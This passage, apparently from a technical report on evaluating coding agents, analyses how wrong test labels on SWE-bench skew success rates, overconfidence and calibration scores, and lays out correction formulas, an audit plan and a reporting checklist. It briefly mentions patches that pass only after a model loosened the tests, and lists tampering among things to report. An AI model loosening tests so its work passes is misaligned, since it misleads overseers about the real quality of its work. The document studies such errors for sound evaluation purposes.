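Combining two audits of leading SWE-bench Verified submissions gives a rough estimate of how many incorrect patches pass the tests and how many correct ones fail. Thirty submissions on 500 tasks make 15,000 graded patches. In the SWE-ABS audit, 11,041 of them passed (74%), and Yu and colleagues rejected 2,184 of those. Aggarwal and Hu found 1,331 failed patches that passed once a model had loosened the tests. Taking both audits at face value leaves 11,041 − 2,184 + 1,331 = 10,188 correct patches, a success rate of 68%. The success rate falls by only 6 points, but 3,515 labels change, or 23% of the total.

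This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because the two lists of 30 submissions share only 26 entries and both audits rely on tests that a model wrote or edited. SWE-ABS also probably rejects some acceptable patches, and the 1,331 is an upper bound. The last row of the next table uses milder assumptions, with 10% of passes wrong (the most defensible figure for Verified) and half of the rescued patches correct (a guess).

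| Assumption | Success rate | Labels changed | α | β | A true AUROC of 0.80 appears as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels right | 74% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.80 |
| Both audits at face value | 68% | 23% | 45% | 13% | 0.64 |
| Milder assumptions | 71% | 12% | 25% | 6% | 0.72 |

Wrong labels may therefore matter more for ranking than for average overconfidence on this benchmark. They could make an agent look mediocre even if its confidence separates good patches from bad ones fairly well.

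### Could wrong labels explain the overconfidence of current agents?

False fails inflate the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues measured after the agents had finished their work. The correction formula gives the false-fail rate, β, that would explain all of it. If no wrong patch passes, the observed pass rate is q = (1 − β)p, where p is the true share of correct patches. The overconfidence disappears when p equals the mean confidence, c, which requires β = 1 − q/c.

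| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Pass rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| β needed, no false passes | 52% | 71% | 56% |
| β needed, pass rate at the top of its 95% interval | 39% | 60% | 40% |
| β needed, 29.2% of passes wrong | 66% | 80% | 69% |

For wrong labels to explain GPT's overconfidence, 38 of its 65 failing patches would have to be correct. The highest direct estimate for SWE-bench Pro is Datacurve's 24%. At that rate and with no false passes, the three models would still be overconfident by 25 to 48 points. The last row uses TestJack's estimate of wrong passes on the same benchmark, and any such passes make wrong labels a less plausible explanation. The overconfidence seems real, although its exact size is uncertain.

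The ranking also remains weak after correcting for wrong labels. GPT's AUROC after the work was 0.58. If 29.2% of its passes were wrong and all its failures were real, the corrected value would be about 0.61. For the true value to be 0.80, v − w would have to be 0.27, which would mean the labels were far less accurate than the combined audits of Verified suggest. Sampling error is a bigger problem here, since it already leaves the 0.58 very uncertain.

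### Where the correction fails

The formula treats α and β as fixed properties of the tests. Yu and colleagues' results for 29 models, all run through a simple command-line agent, show how wrong this can be. Deriving α from these results again requires assuming that every failing patch was wrong.

| | Pass rate | Share of passes rejected | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 23% | 40% |
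| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 28% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.0% | 30% | 3% |

The tests were the same for every model, but α ranged from 3% to 40%, probably because weaker models make cruder mistakes. Applying the pooled α of 36% to Llama 4 Scout gives a success rate of (0.08 − 0.36)/0.64, or −44%. The share of passes that were wrong varied much less, from 21% to 34% across the 29 models.

Lee and colleagues recommend the formula partly because it stays unbiased when the mix of right and wrong answers changes, as long as errors depend only on whether the answer is right. Test labels for coding agents don't seem to meet that condition.

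Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied comparisons of two models that are corrected using a judge's error rates on only one of them. Any difference between the judge's error rates on the two models biases the corrected comparison, and this bias is multiplied by 1/J. In a simulation where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the corrected comparison was worse than the uncorrected one. In real data, an AI judge grading biology answers had a J of 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for another, and a corrected comparison in that subject favored the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, both with intervals. The interval for the difference must include zero to justify sharing error rates between models, but that alone doesn't prove that sharing them is safe.

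The tests' error rates can also vary with a single agent's confidence. The agent may report low confidence on hard tasks and obviously broken patches, and high confidence when it makes plausible mistakes that the tests miss. Suppose α in the 1,000-run example is actually 40% in the top group and 10% in the bottom one. The corrected success rates become 72% and 39% instead of 80% and 30%. The agent is then overconfident by 18 points in the top group and by about 1 point in the bottom one. The same pass rates are consistent with both sets of success rates, and only an audit within each group can show which set is right.

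The results also differ by project, with the SWE-ABS tests rejecting at least one passing patch on 18 of 22 Astropy tasks but only 9 of 32 scikit-learn tasks.

Errors cluster by task because one faulty test mislabels many patches in the same way. Aggarwal and Hu regraded 2,186 patches, and 61% passed. Treating the patches as independent would give a 95% interval of 59% to 63%. They resampled whole tasks instead and got 52% to 69%, about four times as wide. The 2,186 patches therefore provided roughly as much information as 130 independent ones would have, which is close to the number of tasks (108).

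### Calibration methods for unreliable labels

Rescaling an agent's confidence using wrong labels can make its calibration worse. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, found that calibration methods are more sensitive to wrong labels than classifier training is. The remedy, Noisy Temperature Scaling, needs one label per example and an estimate of the label noise. It corrects the accuracy of each confidence group before choosing the temperature, a single number that makes all the confidences more or less extreme.

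Hanada and Futami address the harder case where nobody knows the error rates but each example has several unreliable labels. If two labelers make mistakes independently, they agree more often than chance only to the extent that both track the truth, so how much they agree is evidence of their accuracy. With three such labelers, the evaluator can use the pattern of agreement to work out every error rate and the true success rate. With two, the evaluator also needs two groups of examples with different success rates, such as runs with high and low confidence. In both cases, the evaluator must assume the labelers are right more often than they are misleading, because swapping "correct" and "wrong" throughout would fit the data equally well.

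The method uses the rates to compute corrected labels, which it then uses both to measure ECE and to rescale. On a set of income data with simulated labelers, the original classifiers had an average ECE of 0.066. Rescaling them group by group to the raw labels raised this to 0.092, while rescaling to the corrected labels lowered it to 0.008. In a test on photographs labeled by real people, measuring ECE with the raw labels was misleading. Rescaling to those labels cut ECE from 0.028 to 0.005 when measured against the same kind of labels, but increased it when measured against the reference labels. The corrected method had a worse ECE against the raw labels but a better one against the reference labels.

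A coding evaluation could use the hidden tests, a second test suite and a model reviewer as its three labelers, but they may make the same mistakes. Two suites based on the same reference fix can both miss a requirement that the fix leaves out, and a reviewer that reads the test results will tend to agree with them. If two suites make identical mistakes, they always agree, and the method would give both an estimated error rate of zero. The method also assumes that error rates don't depend on confidence. It seems useful for spotting a bad labeler, but it can't replace a careful review of some patches.

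### An audit plan with sample sizes

Since error rates transfer badly, the safest correction comes from the agent's own runs. If reviewers check a random sample of its passes and a random sample of its failures, the corrected success rate is

$$p = qv + (1-q)w$$

This needs neither α nor β. For a simple random audit, it is the same as taking the success rate among the reviewed patches and adjusting for the difference between their pass rate and the overall pass rate. This approach is called prediction-powered inference. In Fiedler's simulations, a version of it gave reliable intervals even when the labels were poor.

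Reviewing a sample of passes and failures is also more precise than using the correction formula. In the 1,000-run example, reviewing 100 passes and 100 failures gives a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. The correction formula, with α and β estimated from 100 wrong and 100 correct patches, has a margin of 8 points by the method of Lee and colleagues. The raw pass rate has a margin of 3 points.

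| Passes and failures reviewed | 95% margin for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 50 + 50 | ±7 points |
| 100 + 100 | ±5 points |
| 200 + 200 | ±4 points |

These margins assume independent runs. The rate α is much less certain than the success rate. If reviewers find 12 wrong patches among 100 passes, α could be anywhere from 13% to 29% due to sampling error in that figure alone.

1. **Make three or four confidence groups of about equal size.** Fix the boundaries before looking at any labels.
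2. **Review about 50 passes and 50 failures in each group.** With three groups this takes 300 reviews and gives each group in the example a margin of 6 to 8 points. A team that can afford only 100 reviews should correct the overall success rate and leave the groups alone.
3. **Take at most one pass and one failure per task in each group.** Give each verdict a weight equal to the number of runs it stands for. Otherwise tasks with many passes count too little.
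4. **Freeze the evidence first.** *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* freezes both the repository and the full record of the run before its review. Its reviewer is the model that wrote the tests, which an independent audit should avoid, because a test writer may repeat the same misreading of the task.
5. **Compute *v*, *w* and the corrected success rate in each group.** Use these for overconfidence and ECE. For the Brier score, average c² + (1 − 2c)p over the runs, using the corrected rate of each run's group. For AUROC, count the corrected successes and failures at each confidence level, or use the shrinkage formula as an approximation.
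6. **Get the intervals by resampling tasks.** Draw tasks at random with replacement, keep all the runs and verdicts that belong to each, and recompute every score. Aggarwal and Hu repeated this 10,000 times. To compare two agents on the same tasks, use the same draw for both.
7. **Find the error rate that would overturn the conclusion.** This takes one line of arithmetic, as with the three models on SWE-bench Pro, and it can settle an argument that no affordable audit could. If a β of 5% would be enough to erase the overconfidence, the finding is fragile.

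### What to report

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Event | Passing the tests or being correct, with the exact question |
| Data | Number of tasks, runs per task, and how the evaluator treated missing confidences, unresolved runs and tampering |
| Raw scores | Success rate, mean confidence, signed overconfidence, ECE with its groups, Brier score and AUROC with its rule for ties |
| Baseline | Brier score of a constant forecast equal to the success rate |
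| Audit | How the evaluator chose the patches, who reviewed them, and the verdicts by label and confidence group, including undecided ones |
| Error rates | *v*, *w*, α, β and J for each agent, with intervals, and the source of any borrowed rate |
| Corrected scores | Shown beside the raw ones, with intervals from resampled tasks |
| Sensitivity | Results with undecided cases counted both ways, and the error rate that would change the conclusion |

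Reports should include corrected success rates below 0% or above 100% unchanged. Such rates can occur by chance in small groups, but they may also mean that the error rates came from a different agent or set of tasks.
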